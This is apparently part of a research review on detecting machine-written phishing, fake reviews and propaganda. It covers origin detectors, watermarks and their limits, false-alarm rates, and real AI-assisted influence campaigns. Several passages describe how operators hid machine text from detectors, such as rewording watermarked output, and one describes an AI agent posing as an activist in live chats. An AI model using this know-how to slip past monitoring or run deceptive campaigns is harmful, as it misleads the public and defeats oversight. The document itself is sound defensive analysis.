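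The choice of generator also had a large effect. With the same prompts and procedure, SecureNet caught only 7.4% of the phishing written by DeepSeek, while a classifier based on XGBoost caught 87.8%. The XGBoost classifier came from a study of the style of AI-generated phishing, so it may be detecting that AI wrote the text, and its higher catch rate doesn't make it the better phishing detector.

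A detector trained on human-written phishing can also work on machine-written phishing if it learns more than style. Chen and colleagues describe a detector by Nahmias and others that was trained only on traditional phishing and harmless emails. A language model assessed each email for signs of manipulation, and a classifier used those assessments. These signs also helped detect machine-written phishing, although its style was very different.

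The phishing evidence partly contradicts the first half of the news result, because detectors often lose accuracy on machine-written text. The second half remains untested. To test it, researchers would need to train a detector on machine-written emails, both phishing and harmless, then run it on human-written emails of both kinds.

### High scores that may only show origin

Some seemingly excellent results don't show whether the pattern holds, because all the harmful texts were machine-written and all the harmless ones were written by humans. For *Analysis and prevention of AI-based phishing email attacks*, Eze and Shamir (2024) built a collection of 865 machine-written phishing emails. Classifiers told these apart from other email almost perfectly, but all the harmless emails were human-written. They also found that the machine-written phishing had more verbs and pronouns and fewer numbers,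 but a machine-written meeting reminder might share these features.

Adding harmless machine text helps only if there is enough of it. *A Lightweight Defense Mechanism against Next Generation of Phishing Emails* uses 6,242 legitimate and 41,333 phishing emails written by machines, so about 87% of its machine-written emails are phishing. Unless phishing makes up a similar share of the human-written emails, an email's origin still predicts whether it is labeled phishing.

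Studies of reviews often have the same design. *MAiDE-up* (2024) contains 10,000 real hotel reviews and 10,000 written by GPT, in ten languages. Fine-tuned models separated them accurately, but none of the fakes were written by people. In *Combat AI With AI* (2023), people identified machine-written restaurant reviews with 57% accuracy, barely better than guessing, while the best detector reached about 95.5%. The researchers then ran that detector on unverified reviews from the platform. It could have found machine-written ones, but it wasn't trained to recognise fake reviews that people were paid to write.

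This design is easier to justify for reviews, because a fake review is one that doesn't reflect the writer's real experience, and a language model has no such experience. *Text Analysis in Adversarial Settings* (2019) therefore describes machine-written reviews as deceptive about identity, since they are presented as a person's work, and treats detecting them as a different task from detecting fake reviews written by people. But not every machine-written review is fake, since a real hotel guest may ask a chatbot to translate or tidy up an honest one.

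### Paid human reviewers

The best-known collection of human-written fake reviews, by Ott and colleagues, avoids this problem. Science News' *In online reviews, patterns in vocabulary can betray deceit* describes how they recruited 400 people in 2011 to each write one positive review of a Chicago hotel as if they had stayed there, then added 400 real reviews from TripAdvisor. Human judges did little better than chance at telling them apart, while a combination of two automated methods was nearly 90% accurate. People wrote all the reviews, so the methods can't have relied on machine style.

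The classifiers may have relied on other differences between crowd workers and hotel guests. *Decoding deception in the online marketplace* (Salminen, Mustak and colleagues, 2025) cites later research in which classifiers trained on crowdsourced fake reviews did poorly on fake reviews posted on Yelp. Detectors can therefore fail on new data even when people wrote all the reviews.

Human-written fake reviews also vary in style. Salminen and colleagues list several studies that associate first-person pronouns with fake reviews, but other researchers hold that liars avoid them. *Text Analysis in Adversarial Settings* reports that fake reviews by expert writers were highly informative, although researchers commonly assume that fake reviews lack detail. A detector trained on reviews by hurried crowd workers might therefore miss those written by professionals.

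### Do detectors of machine-written reviews catch human fakes?

In *Creating and detecting fake reviews of online products*, Kandpal, Jung and colleagues (2022) used GPT-2, a 2019 model, to generate product reviews from Amazon data. Their classifier detected these reviews almost perfectly, and they report that it also worked on human-written fakes. If so, detection carried over from machine-written to human-written text better for reviews than for news.

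Older studies suggest otherwise. *Stay On-Topic* (2018), which generated restaurant reviews with a translation model, found that detectors trained on one type of fake review were not effective on others. *Automated Crowdturfing Attacks and Defenses in Online Review Systems* (2017) found that an established fake-review classifier, which used 77 linguistic features, had low precision on machine-written reviews. The generators in both studies were much weaker than today's models, so the results may not apply to text from current models.

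*Data Augmentation for Fake Reviews Detection in Multiple Languages and Multiple Domains* (Liu and Poesio, 2025) provides the most detailed figures. Its generators, based on the open models OPT and GLM, took the first and last sentences of a human review and filled in the middle. Liu and Poesio then trained RoBERTa on different mixtures and tested it on human-written reviews from Amazon, Yelp and DianPing, a Chinese restaurant site. The table gives the share of human-written fakes that RoBERTa caught.

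| Training data | Amazon | Yelp | DianPing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human reviews | 62% | 46% | 43% |
| Human reviews and machine versions, each labelled like its source | 82% | 51% | 51% |
| Human reviews and machine versions, with every machine version labelled fake | 59% | 5% | 5% |
| Machine versions only, each labelled like its source | Not tested | 58% | 55% |

On Yelp and DianPing, the detector trained only on machine-written versions caught more human-written fakes than the one trained on human reviews, but it also raised more false alarms. For DianPing, the published accuracy, precision and recall imply that the false-positive rate rose from about 13% to 18%. Recall rose by more than the false-positive rate did, which is the opposite of what happened with news.

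The test reviews probably leaked into the training data, though. Liu and Poesio fine-tuned the DianPing generator on the whole collection, including the reviews they later used for testing. They also seem to have made machine versions of those test reviews. Their human training set had 2,152 DianPing reviews, 80% of a total of 2,690, but they generated 2,702 machine versions, about as many as the full total. Since each version keeps two sentences of its source, the detector may have been trained on parts of the test reviews with the correct labels.

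The Amazon results also suggest that some of the test answers leaked into the training data. A detector trained on DeRev, a separate set of book reviews, was 48% accurate on Amazon reviews. Adding human Amazon reviews to its training raised that to 58%, but adding machine versions of Amazon reviews instead raised it to 83%. The machine versions would be unlikely to improve accuracy so much more than the originals without such a leak.

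The drop to 5%, which looks like strong evidence that detectors use origin as a shortcut, may also be an error. The training counts for DianPing list 680 real reviews and 1,472 fake ones, although about two-thirds of the collection is real. The labels may have been swapped, in which case the machine versions all went into the "real" class, and the detector missed human fakes because it had learned to classify nearly everything as real. On Amazon, where the classes were balanced, labelling every machine version fake made the detector miss only three more of the 85 fakes in the test.

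The "real" machine versions are also an imperfect substitute for honest reviews that a chatbot has polished. One version of a DianPing review added a price of three yuan that wasn't in the original. Liu and Poesio acknowledge that a model that hasn't read a book will probably get its content wrong, so the resulting review could count as fake whatever its source.

Tukmacheva, Oseledets and Frolov (2023), in *Mitigating Human and Computer Opinion Fraud via Contrastive Learning*, criticize detectors for focusing on machine-written reviews and ignoring paid human writers. They tried to cover both, but simulated the human fakes by swapping reviewers' personal details between existing reviews. Nobody wrote those texts to deceive, so a detector that can detect the swaps might still miss fake reviews by paid writers.

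The studies of reviews therefore don't establish that a detector trained on human-written reviews works on machine-written ones, or vice versa. A better test would start with honest guests' reviews and paid fakes about the same hotels, and have a current model reword both. Researchers could train on the human versions and test on the machine ones, then do the reverse, keeping all versions of a review on the same side of the train-test split.

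Platforms can also use reviewers' behaviour to detect fake reviews. Salminen and colleagues cite research on Yelp in which behaviour strongly predicted fake reviews, while linguistic features were ineffective at finding them. How often an account posts, how new it is and what share of its reviews are positive can help with detection whether a person or a model wrote the text, as sender data can with phishing emails.

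## Can monitors rely on detecting that a text was machine-written?

Detectors of machine-written text aren't reliable enough to determine whether a machine wrote a single post. Monitors might want to check this first because harm classifiers often work better on human writing than on machine writing, or the reverse. A trained detector can label most human text on an unfamiliar subject as machine-written. When machine-written posts are rare, even a fairly accurate detector produces more false alarms than correct flags. Watermarks are more dependable, but only some developers add them.

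### How origin detectors work

| Method | How it works | What it needs | When it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained classifier | Learns from labelled human and machine texts | Many examples similar to the texts it will check | New subjects, kinds of writing or models |
| Predictability test | Measures how easily a language model can predict the words | A language model and a suitable threshold | Formulaic human writing, unusual machine writing |
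| Style matching | Compares a text's style with a few samples from a known model | Samples from every suspected model | Models nobody has sampled, very short texts |
| Watermark check | Looks for a pattern that the developer built into the word choices | The developer's cooperation and secret key | Short, factual or rewritten texts, models without a watermark |

*Detecting the Machine* (Baidya, Baidya and Chawla, 2026) compares several kinds of detector on answers to questions. Each human answer is paired with one by ChatGPT in the HC3 collection, and with one by Mistral-7B, a small open model, in the ELI5 collection. The researchers matched human and machine answers by length so that detectors could not use length to tell them apart. Trained classifiers did best by far when the training and test answers came from the same collection, with RoBERTa's AUC above 0.999 on both.

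Predictability tests need no training examples. They calculate a text's perplexity from the probability that a language model gives to each of its *T* tokens:

perplexity = exp[−(1/*T*) · Σ log *p*(token, given the tokens before it)]

ChatGPT's answers in HC3 were generally more predictable than people's, with a median perplexity of 11 versus 44 when measured with GPT-2. In ELI5, the medians were 18 for Mistral and 40 for people. Perplexity tests reached AUCs of 0.89 to 0.93, depending on the collection and the model used to measure perplexity. Even with the best possible threshold, chosen using the test answers themselves, they misclassified 11% to 18% of answers. A press release or legal notice written by a person can also be very predictable, and would likely cause a false alarm.

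A prompted language model did no better. GPT-4o-mini's AUC was 0.85 on HC3 and 0.91 on ELI5, and it fell to 0.72 and 0.78 when the prompt included labelled examples.

Style matching might adapt faster to new models because it needs no retraining. A monitor could use Rivera Soto and colleagues' method to compute style vectors for a few samples from a new model, average them, and measure how close a suspicious text is to that average. But the monitor may be unable to get samples if a covert operator has fine-tuned the model privately.

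### Unfamiliar subjects

A monitor usually has to check texts unlike those in any training set. In *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026; not the HateBench team) measured how much this affects detection. They used MAGE, a collection of about 437,000 texts from ten sources, including Reddit debates, Yelp reviews and news articles, with machine text from 27 models. They trained RoBERTa Large on nine sources and tested it on the tenth, repeating this for every source. The same models supplied the machine text throughout, so only the subject and the kind of writing changed.

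The ten tests together used 5,000 human and 5,000 machine texts. The detector gave 3,019 of the human texts, about 60%, a machine probability of at least 0.95. Of all its scores, 99.4% were either at least 0.95 or at most 0.05, but only 69% of these extreme scores were on the correct side. Of the roughly 3,080 extreme errors, 3,019 were false alarms. So the detector missed hardly any machine text, and its main fault was classifying unfamiliar human writing as machine-written.

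The detector still ranked the texts fairly well, with an average AUC of 0.934, because most machine texts scored higher than the misjudged human ones. A stricter threshold would remove many of the false alarms. With a threshold that flagged only 1% of human texts, the detector caught 58.8% of machine texts on average, ranging from 27.4% for one collection of news articles to 86.6% for the Reddit debates. On familiar sources it caught 80.1%. But to set such a threshold, a monitor needs texts on the new subject that are known to be human-written. The results for single sources are also noisy, because 1% of 500 human texts is only five texts.

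Detectors did even worse on a different collection, where the models that wrote the texts changed as well as the subject. One detector trained on academic peer reviews caught 99.9% of the machine-written reviews in its own collection but only 3.4% of the machine-written texts in MAGE, with the false-positive rate again at 1%. Training on several collections at once helped, but recall on a new collection stayed far below recall on a familiar one.

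A few labelled examples from the new subject also helped somewhat. Shen and colleagues trained a version of the detector to adjust quickly, then gave it ten human and ten machine texts from each unseen source. Average recall rose from 58.8% to 62.5%, and to 69.0% when they combined this version with the original. They report that the combination improved results on all ten sources, which is true of AUC, but recall fell slightly on one. Using 50 examples of each kind instead of ten made almost no difference.

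Old posts could supply the human examples. The researchers treated only the peer reviews written up to 2022 as reliably human. But old posts can't cover subjects that have come up since, and the machine examples would have to resemble the output of whatever system an unknown operator is using.

Baidya and colleagues found a similar problem when they trained DeBERTa on HC3 and tested it on ELI5. Its AUC was still 0.876, but on average it assigned the human answers a 0.85 probability of being machine-written. Its accuracy was 57%, compared with 50% for guessing.

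Baidya and colleagues conclude that a change of subject harms detection more than a change of model. A RoBERTa detector trained only on ChatGPT's answers had AUCs between 0.976 and 0.993 when five open models that weren't in its training data answered HC3 questions. It did much worse when one of those models, Qwen2.5-1.5B, answered ELI5 questions. Catching 95% of the model's answers there would have meant wrongly flagging 41% of the human ones.

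The comparison doesn't fully support that conclusion. About 69% of HC3's questions come from the same Reddit forum as ELI5's, so the subject matter can't differ much between the two collections. The detectors may have reacted to a difference in how the collections were prepared. The five models were also small and dated from 2024 or earlier. Shan and colleagues' style classifier had more trouble with recent commercial models than with most open ones, so a change of model may matter more today.

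### Short posts in many languages

Most research on origin detection has used English texts longer than a social media post. *MultiSocial* (Macko, Kopal and colleagues, 2024) covers 472,097 posts in 22 languages from five platforms, about 58,000 of them written by people and the rest by seven language models. Detectors trained on social media posts could recognize machine-written ones, but the results depended on which platform the training posts came from, which is another case of distribution shift.

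*Evaluation of Multilingual LLMs Personalized Text Generation Capabilities* (2026) tested posts that models had tailored to particular groups and platforms. Three existing multilingual detectors had an average recall of 72% for Ukrainian, 75% for English, German and Slovenian, and 82% for Hungarian. Twitter's length limit made detection harder. Texts from the smaller Qwen3 models were the easiest to detect. The researchers think noise and failed translations affected the results, so some of the recall may come from botched texts that a competent operator would not post.

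These figures don't include a false-positive rate, so they can't show how well the three detectors tell machine posts from human ones.

### False alarms in a million posts

Suppose a monitor checks a million posts, of which 1% are machine-written, with a detector that has a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 5%. It correctly flags 9,000 of the 10,000 machine-written posts. It also flags 5% of the 990,000 human posts, which is 49,500. Precision is then:

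9,000 / (9,000 + 49,500) ≈ 15%

More than five in six flagged posts are written by people. The table shows how this fraction changes with the detector and the share of machine-written posts.

| Machine-written share | Recall | False-positive rate | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 5% | 9,000 | 49,500 | 15% |
| 1% | 59% | 1% | 5,900 | 9,900 | 37% |
| 1% | 90% | 0.1% | 9,000 | 990 | 90% |
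| 30% | 90% | 5% | 270,000 | 35,000 | 89% |

The second row uses roughly the average recall that Shen and colleagues measured on unseen subjects with a strict threshold. If the monitor instead flagged every post scoring at least 0.95, and human posts received scores like those of the human texts in that study, it would raise about 598,000 false alarms.

Pooling an account's posts cancels out a detector's random mistakes, but not mistakes caused by something all the posts share, such as their subject or the writer's usual style, because the detector will repeat those on every post.

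### Can people tell?

Human reviewers can't easily identify false alarms by reading the flagged texts. In *Can Humans Tell?*, 1,054 people rated news fragments on a slider from "certainly machine" to "certainly human". Over 2,318 judgments, the ratings for human and machine text did not differ significantly. The average rating for text from each of the six models, from Llama 2 13B to GPT-4o, was between 0.44 and 0.55, where 0.5 is the middle of the slider.

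The study is weaker evidence than its size suggests. About 98% of the fragments were machine-written, so if people saw them in that proportion, only about 46 judgments were of human text. With so few, the test could have missed a modest ability to tell the two apart, such as picking the human text out of a pair 59% of the time. The counts are also inconsistent. Each participant reportedly judged at least five fragments, which would make more than 5,000 judgments.

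Experience with the material seems to help people tell whether a human or a machine wrote a text. It helped Casula and colleagues' two annotators, who identified the source 88% of the time. Their task was in some ways easier than judging news, because stilted politeness looks odd in a hateful comment, whereas people expect news to be formal, and because the machine-written text came from only three models. In the JudgeGPT study, participants who said they were more familiar with fake news tended to judge the source more accurately (correlation of 0.35).

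Brief training may not teach people to recognize machine-written text. *A Cross-Cultural Assessment of Human Ability to Detect LLM-Generated Fake News* (Schlippe, Wölfel and Mabokela, 2025) cites earlier research in which untrained people identified GPT-3's text no better than chance, and guidelines and examples raised their accuracy only to 55%. Fatigue also limits detection, since accuracy on JudgeGPT fell after about 30 fragments.

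Knowing the subject doesn't necessarily make up for being unable to recognize machine writing. Schlippe and colleagues asked 89 people to rate ten true articles about South Africa and ten false versions written by GPT-4o, from 1 for "definitely fake" to 5 for "definitely true". The published averages imply a rating of 3.26 for the true articles and 3.38 for the false ones. South Africans rated both higher than other participants did, so they were better at accepting true news but worse at rejecting false news. Participants judged truth rather than origin, but reviewers who can't tell the origin of a text have to rely on its content.

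### How a text watermark works

A watermark removes much of the guesswork because the developer puts the evidence into the text. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) describes the method used for its Claude models, a version of Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text. At many points in a sentence, either of two words would do equally well, such as "overcast" or "grey", and the model normally uses a random number to choose between them. With the watermark, the choice depends instead on a secret key and the preceding few words. Readers don't notice the difference, but anyone with the key can check how well the words match the choices it would have produced.

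Watermarks are much easier to detect in long texts than in short ones. *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)* (Stellman, 2026) covers two watermarking schemes, one of which is the green-list method. In a simple version of this method, the key marks half of the vocabulary as "green" at each step, and the model picks green words more often than it otherwise would. About half the words in a human text will be green by chance. Suppose the share in watermarked text is 64%. A 25-word watermarked post would then have 16 green words, and a person's post of that length would have at least that many about 11% of the time. A 200-word watermarked text would have 128, and fewer than one in 10,000 human texts of that length would have at least that many.

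Factual passages also carry less of the watermark, because it can't influence the choice of word when only one is correct, as in the title of a book. Rewriting every word removes the watermark completely. The key identifies only one developer's text, so a negative result doesn't mean that a person wrote the text. Another developer's model may have written it.

Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) reports that the watermark may turn up in human writing that Claude only proofread, formatted or translated, so a positive result doesn't prove that Claude wrote the original. Translation is the clearest case, because Claude chooses every word. Anthropic expects the mark will often be too faint to detect after light proofreading, which changes few words.

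Most people can't check whether a text carries Claude's watermark. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* describes the text detector as a private preview open to regulators, journalists, fact-checkers and independent researchers, among others, so professional monitors may qualify. The page lists 19 Claude models with text watermarks, though on six older ones the watermark may be unreliable if a developer changes sampling settings such as temperature.

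### The EU's marking rules

Anthropic added the watermark to comply with the EU's AI Act. Article 50(2) requires providers of generative AI to mark synthetic text, images, audio and video in a form that software can read. According to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, this duty has applied to new systems since August 2, 2026. An amending law, summarized by the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026), gave systems already on the market until December 2. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

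The Code is voluntary and sets out one way to comply with the law. About 190 organizations have signed it, by Anthropic's count. It does less for text than for other media. The law firm PLMJ notes that the Code treats watermark detection in free-form text as one of the less reliable methods and restricts access to specialists. Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting, explained that watermarking harms quality only in very short texts, and that the drafters set the threshold at 200 tokens, or roughly 150 words (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*). Most social media posts are shorter than that, so a monitor shouldn't expect to find watermarks in them.

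Watermarking doesn't work on models that people run privately. The watermark is added as the model picks each word, and anyone who downloads an open model controls that step and can use ordinary random numbers instead. As Baidya and colleagues point out, watermarking needs the model provider's cooperation, which the operator of something like GPT-4chan has no reason to give. An operator can also write with a watermarked commercial model and have an open one reword the result. Watermarks will therefore mostly identify people who aren't trying to hide their use of AI.

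### Machine-written doesn't mean harmful

Ordinary people also use language models to translate, correct their grammar and write posts they could have written themselves. The AI Act's marking duty doesn't cover AI that assists with editing or leaves the user's input substantially unchanged, according to a summary on the legal site Mondaq.

Some verification software nevertheless treats machine authorship as a warning sign. *A Browser-based Open Source Assistant for Multimodal Content Verification* (2026) describes a tool that shows how much of a text is probably machine-written, as one of several credibility signals. The researchers say that machine translation and grammar correction are legitimate, and that their classifier looks only for machine text with a malicious purpose. But the wording often doesn't reveal that purpose, since the same model could produce the same paragraph about a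 vaccine for a health worker or for somebody running fifty fake accounts.

How much machine authorship reveals depends on how much more often campaigns use models than everyone else does:

odds that a machine-written post belongs to a campaign = odds for any post × (share of campaign posts that are machine-written / share of other posts that are machine-written)

Suppose 10,000 of a million posts belong to a campaign that writes everything with a language model, and ordinary users write 20% of the other posts with one. A detector that identified machine-written text perfectly would flag all 10,000 campaign posts and 198,000 others, so about 5% of the flagged posts would belong to the campaign. If ordinary users wrote half their posts with a model, that share would fall to 2%.

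## What exposed real influence campaigns that used AI?

Investigators have exposed AI-assisted influence campaigns mainly through the operators' mistakes, and seldom by recognizing machine writing. Some operators accidentally posted a chatbot's refusal. Others ran supposedly separate websites from one server, or described their plans to a chatbot whose developer kept a record. Most of the known campaigns reached few people, but investigators are less likely to find careful ones.

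### The fox8 botnet

In 2023, ChatGPT's refusals often contained the words "as an AI language model". A program that posts ChatGPT's output without checking it will post the refusals too. Yang and Menczer (2023), in *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*, searched Twitter for the phrase and found 12,226 tweets by 9,112 accounts. The phrase alone was weak evidence that a program ran the account, since 76 of the 100 accounts they checked by hand seemed to belong to people sharing ChatGPT's answers.

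Among the other accounts, Yang and Menczer noticed some that kept linking to the same three websites posing as news outlets. All three sites were registered on February 8 and 9, 2023, and they shared a design and an IP address. Of the 9,112 accounts, 1,140 linked to at least one of the sites, and Yang and Menczer named this group "fox8" after one of them. The accounts in the group had 74 followers on average. They mostly promoted cryptocurrency, and the sites urged visitors to install suspicious software, so the aim was probably profit, though nobody has identified the operator.

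The accounts stood out as a group. Each followed about 13 others, with far less variation than in a real social network. Fox8 accounts were also about 12 times as likely to have replied to one another as accounts in a comparison group were. Individually, they looked ordinary, with stolen selfies and a mix of tweets, replies and retweets. Botometer, a tool that rates accounts on more than 1,000 features, flagged almost none of them.

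Origin detectors did little better. GPTZero gave every tweet a machine probability near zero, even the refusals. OpenAI's own detector, averaged over each account's tweets, reached an F1 of 0.84 on a set with equal numbers of bot and human accounts. At the same threshold, it flagged 815 of 1,986 randomly chosen accounts, or 41%. Yang and Menczer checked the 250 highest-scoring accounts by hand and found only a few that looked suspicious. Some of the 250 had posted little more than "thank you" or "amen", which the detector scored above its threshold.

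The hand-checked sample also suggests that the search for shared links probably missed hundreds of bots that had made the same mistake. If 24% of the 9,112 accounts were bots, there were about 2,200, nearly twice as many as in fox8. A sample of 100 gives only a rough estimate, somewhere between 1,400 and 3,000. The count also leaves out any fox8 account that never posted a refusal.

### A propaganda site before and after it adopted a language model

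*Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) studied DC Weekly, a Russian influence campaign's website that posed as an American news outlet. The BBC and Clemson University exposed it in December 2023. Until September 20, 2023, the site mostly copied articles word for word from outlets such as The Gateway Pundit and RT. It then began using a language model to rewrite articles, largely from Fox News and Russian state media.

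The researchers could date the switch because some of the articles contained notes generated by the model, including a credit to "OpenAI's GPT-3 language model" and a comment that the article "adopts a cynical tone" about the US government. After the switch, searching for a sentence no longer turned up the original article. But the researchers could still match many of the stories to their originals, because DC Weekly published them on the same day with the same facts, quotations and images.

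Researchers collected 22,889 articles from April to November 2023 and measured three changes, the first of which was in volume. After the switch to AI, the site published 2.4 times as many articles a day as it had during its busier period before the switch. Output had dropped in the two months just before the switch, so comparing with those months would have exaggerated the increase. The operators may also have changed other things at the same time, such as staffing.

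The second was the range of topics. A statistical model estimated what share *p* of each article belonged to each of 28 topics, and the researchers calculated the article's entropy:

*H* = −Σ *p* log *p*

Average entropy per article rose from 0.29 to 0.45, which means that individual articles mixed topics more. The researchers interpret the rise as broader coverage, but a site that published 28 articles, each entirely on a different topic, would score zero. Other results are better evidence that the content changed. Between June and October, the average score for mentioning guns rose from 0.29 to 0.69, and for crime from 0.61 to 0.83. Both increases remained after the researchers accounted for coverage of Ukraine and Israel. The new sources could explain these increases, but the model may have made those sources usable by adding a slant that mainstream articles lacked.

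Wack and colleagues tested persuasiveness by having 880 American adults read articles about the war in Ukraine, drawn from ten published before the switch and ten published after. Both sets made readers more likely to agree with an article's main claim. The older articles were slightly more persuasive, but the difference was not statistically significant, and readers found the site equally credible either way. With only 20 articles, the test could have missed a modest difference. It also compared the model's rewrites with articles mostly written by professionals at partisan outlets.

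The machine-written articles were probably there mainly to make the site look like a real newspaper. The site's most successful articles were more than a dozen fabricated stories, mostly about Ukrainian corruption. One accused President Zelensky of buying luxury yachts, and tens of thousands of people on social media repeated it, including members of Congress.

### Six campaigns from 2025 and 2026

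AI companies now publish many of the new cases. The first three in the table come from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). The Godsin and Takaichi cases come from OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), and the Burke Institute case from OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026). Both companies rate campaigns on the Breakout Scale, which runs from Category One (activity confined to one platform) to Category Six. Category Four includes campaigns that reach mainstream media.

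| Campaign | Who ran it | What the model wrote | What exposed it | Audience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 70 fake news sites | LKM Company, a French advertising agency, for unknown clients | Articles in about 20 languages, including slanted rewrites of real news | Near-identical articles within three minutes; shared hosting | Little engagement (Category Two) |
| Radio Lengo Songo, Central African Republic | A Russian speaker linked to the Wagner Group's influence branch | Scripts, posts and staff contracts | A tip from the research project All Eyes on Wagner | Daily FM broadcasts (Category Four) |
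| Tweets praising Kenya's energy minister | One person, client unknown | Batches of exactly 50 tweets | A tip from OpenAI | No real people reached (Category One) |
| "Dr Manuel Godsin" | A user probably in Russia | Commentary on African politics | A lead from Meta; no trace of the author | Few social media followers, but articles on African news sites (low Category Four) |
| International Burke Institute | Users very probably in Russia | Posts promoting a supposed think tank | ChatGPT activity; copied articles | Few views; related Telegram channels with 10,000–20,000 followers (low Category Three) |
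| Attacks on the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi | A person associated with Chinese law enforcement | Edited status reports, but apparently none of the posts | The user's own reports to ChatGPT | Mostly no engagement |

The Takaichi case shows that an AI company's own records can help expose an influence campaign. In October 2025, the user asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against Takaichi, who soon became prime minister, and the model refused. Later that month, the user asked it to polish a report on the same campaign, which had evidently gone ahead without ChatGPT's help. OpenAI searched for a hashtag mentioned in the report and found memes on several sites, posted by accounts mostly created in late October. An origin detector trained to recognize ChatGPT's writing would not have helped, because the posts don't appear to have come from ChatGPT.

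A company can also search the internet for exact copies of what its model wrote. A user linked to Rybar, a Russian propaganda network, generated seven tweets from one prompt, and OpenAI found six of them on X, posted by six accounts with no declared connection to Rybar. This kind of search works on posts far too short for an origin detector, but only if the company's own model wrote the text and nobody has edited it much.

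The companies say less about what first made them suspicious. For seven of its nine influence cases, Anthropic credits only its own investigations or detection systems. Investigators connected the French agency's sites through their shared hosting and near-simultaneous articles, but other clues may have led them to the account.

Style played a small part in exposing these campaigns, and some operators tried to disguise it. The user behind the Godsin articles sometimes asked ChatGPT to avoid em dashes. One article appeared on a Ghanaian site with its dashes stripped out, which left the text garbled. The Burke Institute's most revealing language error was in an article on its website that ChatGPT hadn't written. The article called Germany's "traffic-light" government the "Svetofor coalition", using the Russian word for a traffic light. OpenAI also checked 36 of the site's articles and found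 that 34 were copied from elsewhere, some with the wrong author's name.

### How campaign text differs from laboratory text

Laboratory studies often use complete articles that a model wrote in a single pass. In the persuasion experiment described by Stanford HAI (2024), GPT-3 wrote three articles on each topic, and the researchers discarded any that were much shorter or longer than the human-written propaganda so that the texts would be comparable. But much of the text in real campaigns is shorter, and people or other software often change it before publication.

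OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes a typical example. Users probably in China prompted ChatGPT in Chinese for short English comments claiming that data centers were raising Americans' electricity bills. Accounts on X then posted the comments beside links to real news stories. OpenAI depends on data centers and so has an interest in this subject, but it acknowledges that the debate is legitimate. The comments deceived readers mainly about who was speaking. A classifier for falsehoods or hate speech would have no good basis for flagging such a comment.

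Most of the other campaigns also mixed true, slanted and false material. The French agency rewrote the same news story with opposite political slants for different audiences. The Kenyan tweets praised a minister for stopping an electricity price rise. *Generative Propaganda*, a different study with a similar title, interviewed people who make political content in India and found that their aim was more to persuade than to deceive. They often made their use of AI obvious to reduce legal and reputational risk.

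A detector's recall on false news is therefore weak evidence of how many campaign posts it would catch, because many of those posts have no "false" label to recover. The most relevant laboratory tests have a model rewrite an existing article, as DC Weekly and the French agency did. Even these tests usually change the article in a different way than the campaigns did. For example, Wu and colleagues made false stories sound sober, whereas DC Weekly made mainstream news sound more partisan.

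Some campaigns do resemble laboratory experiments. In Bangladesh, one person used 29 Claude accounts and a program called "fake_news_3.py" to generate at least 300 false stories supporting the Awami League, a party then out of power. The operator boasted that "no one knows the news is fake." But Anthropic reports that the stories were meant for videos and livestreams aimed at rural viewers with limited literacy. A text classifier would need a transcript, and its accuracy on written articles might not carry over to spoken Bengali.

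### Known campaigns are the ones somebody caught

Campaigns whose operators make mistakes are easier to find, so they are overrepresented among the known cases. Suppose 40 campaigns are careless and 60 are careful. If investigators catch half of the careless ones and 5% of the careful ones, they will find 20 careless campaigns and 3 careful ones. Careless campaigns would then make up 87% of known cases, although they are only 40% of all campaigns. Yang and Menczer call fox8 "the tip of the iceberg" for this reason.

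The selection also affects what researchers see inside a campaign. About 81% of fox8's 1,205 self-revealing tweets were refusals to write something harmful or hateful. Harmless requests rarely trigger refusals, so this doesn't show that most of fox8's output was hateful. The DC Weekly data is less affected because the researchers had a nearly complete archive of the site's articles, but it covers only one site, which had already been identified.

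Which campaigns are exposed also depends on who investigates. OpenAI and Anthropic can see only the prompts sent to their own models. The user in the Takaichi case described running Chinese open models such as DeepSeek and Qwen on local machines, which would leave no record with an American company. OpenAI learned of this only because the same person also used ChatGPT. Anthropic says it chose its most notable and novel cases, so they aren't a representative sample even of the misuse it found.

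Investigators may also be sharing less information. According to Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025), the FBI, the State Department and the US cybersecurity agency CISA have cut the offices that exchanged information about foreign campaigns with companies. Two of the six cases in the table began when one technology company alerted another, and a third began with a tip from outside researchers.

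It is hard to say whether the known campaigns are more or less influential than campaigns overall. Campaigns with large audiences attract more scrutiny, which would make successful ones overrepresented among known cases. But AI companies sometimes stop campaigns before they have had time to find an audience, which would have the opposite effect.

### Would coordinated AI agents change this?

In most of the known cases, the model did the writing or office work while people ran the campaign. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) warn that AI agents could run campaigns themselves. They define a malicious swarm as a set of agents that have lasting identities and memories, coordinate while varying what they write, adapt to reactions in real time, need little human oversight and can work across platforms.

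Schroeder and colleagues start from the limits of human labour. *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* reports that Russia's Internet Research Agency had a team of 400 people in 2016, who published almost 1,000 items a week at their height. The Bangladeshi operator worked alone. Schroeder and colleagues point out that, despite the agency's size, 1% of Twitter users saw 70% of its content there, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. They argue that AI agents could overcome the limits on cost and speed by running thousands of personas, testing many versions of a message and spreading the ones that work. Because the personas would differ in how they write and when they post, detectors that look for suspiciously similar accounts might miss them. Readers might then mistake one operator's view for that of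 a majority.

The closest published case is a campaign that Anthropic links to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran, an exiled opposition group. Its operators shared an AI agent that had long-term memory files and could keep producing content without a person directing each session. They had the agent study about 8,400 of a real activist's Telegram posts and then hold live conversations with the activist's contacts. The campaign matches much of the definition, but a committee still approved content, and Anthropic doesn't describe the agent automatically adjusting its messages based on engagement.

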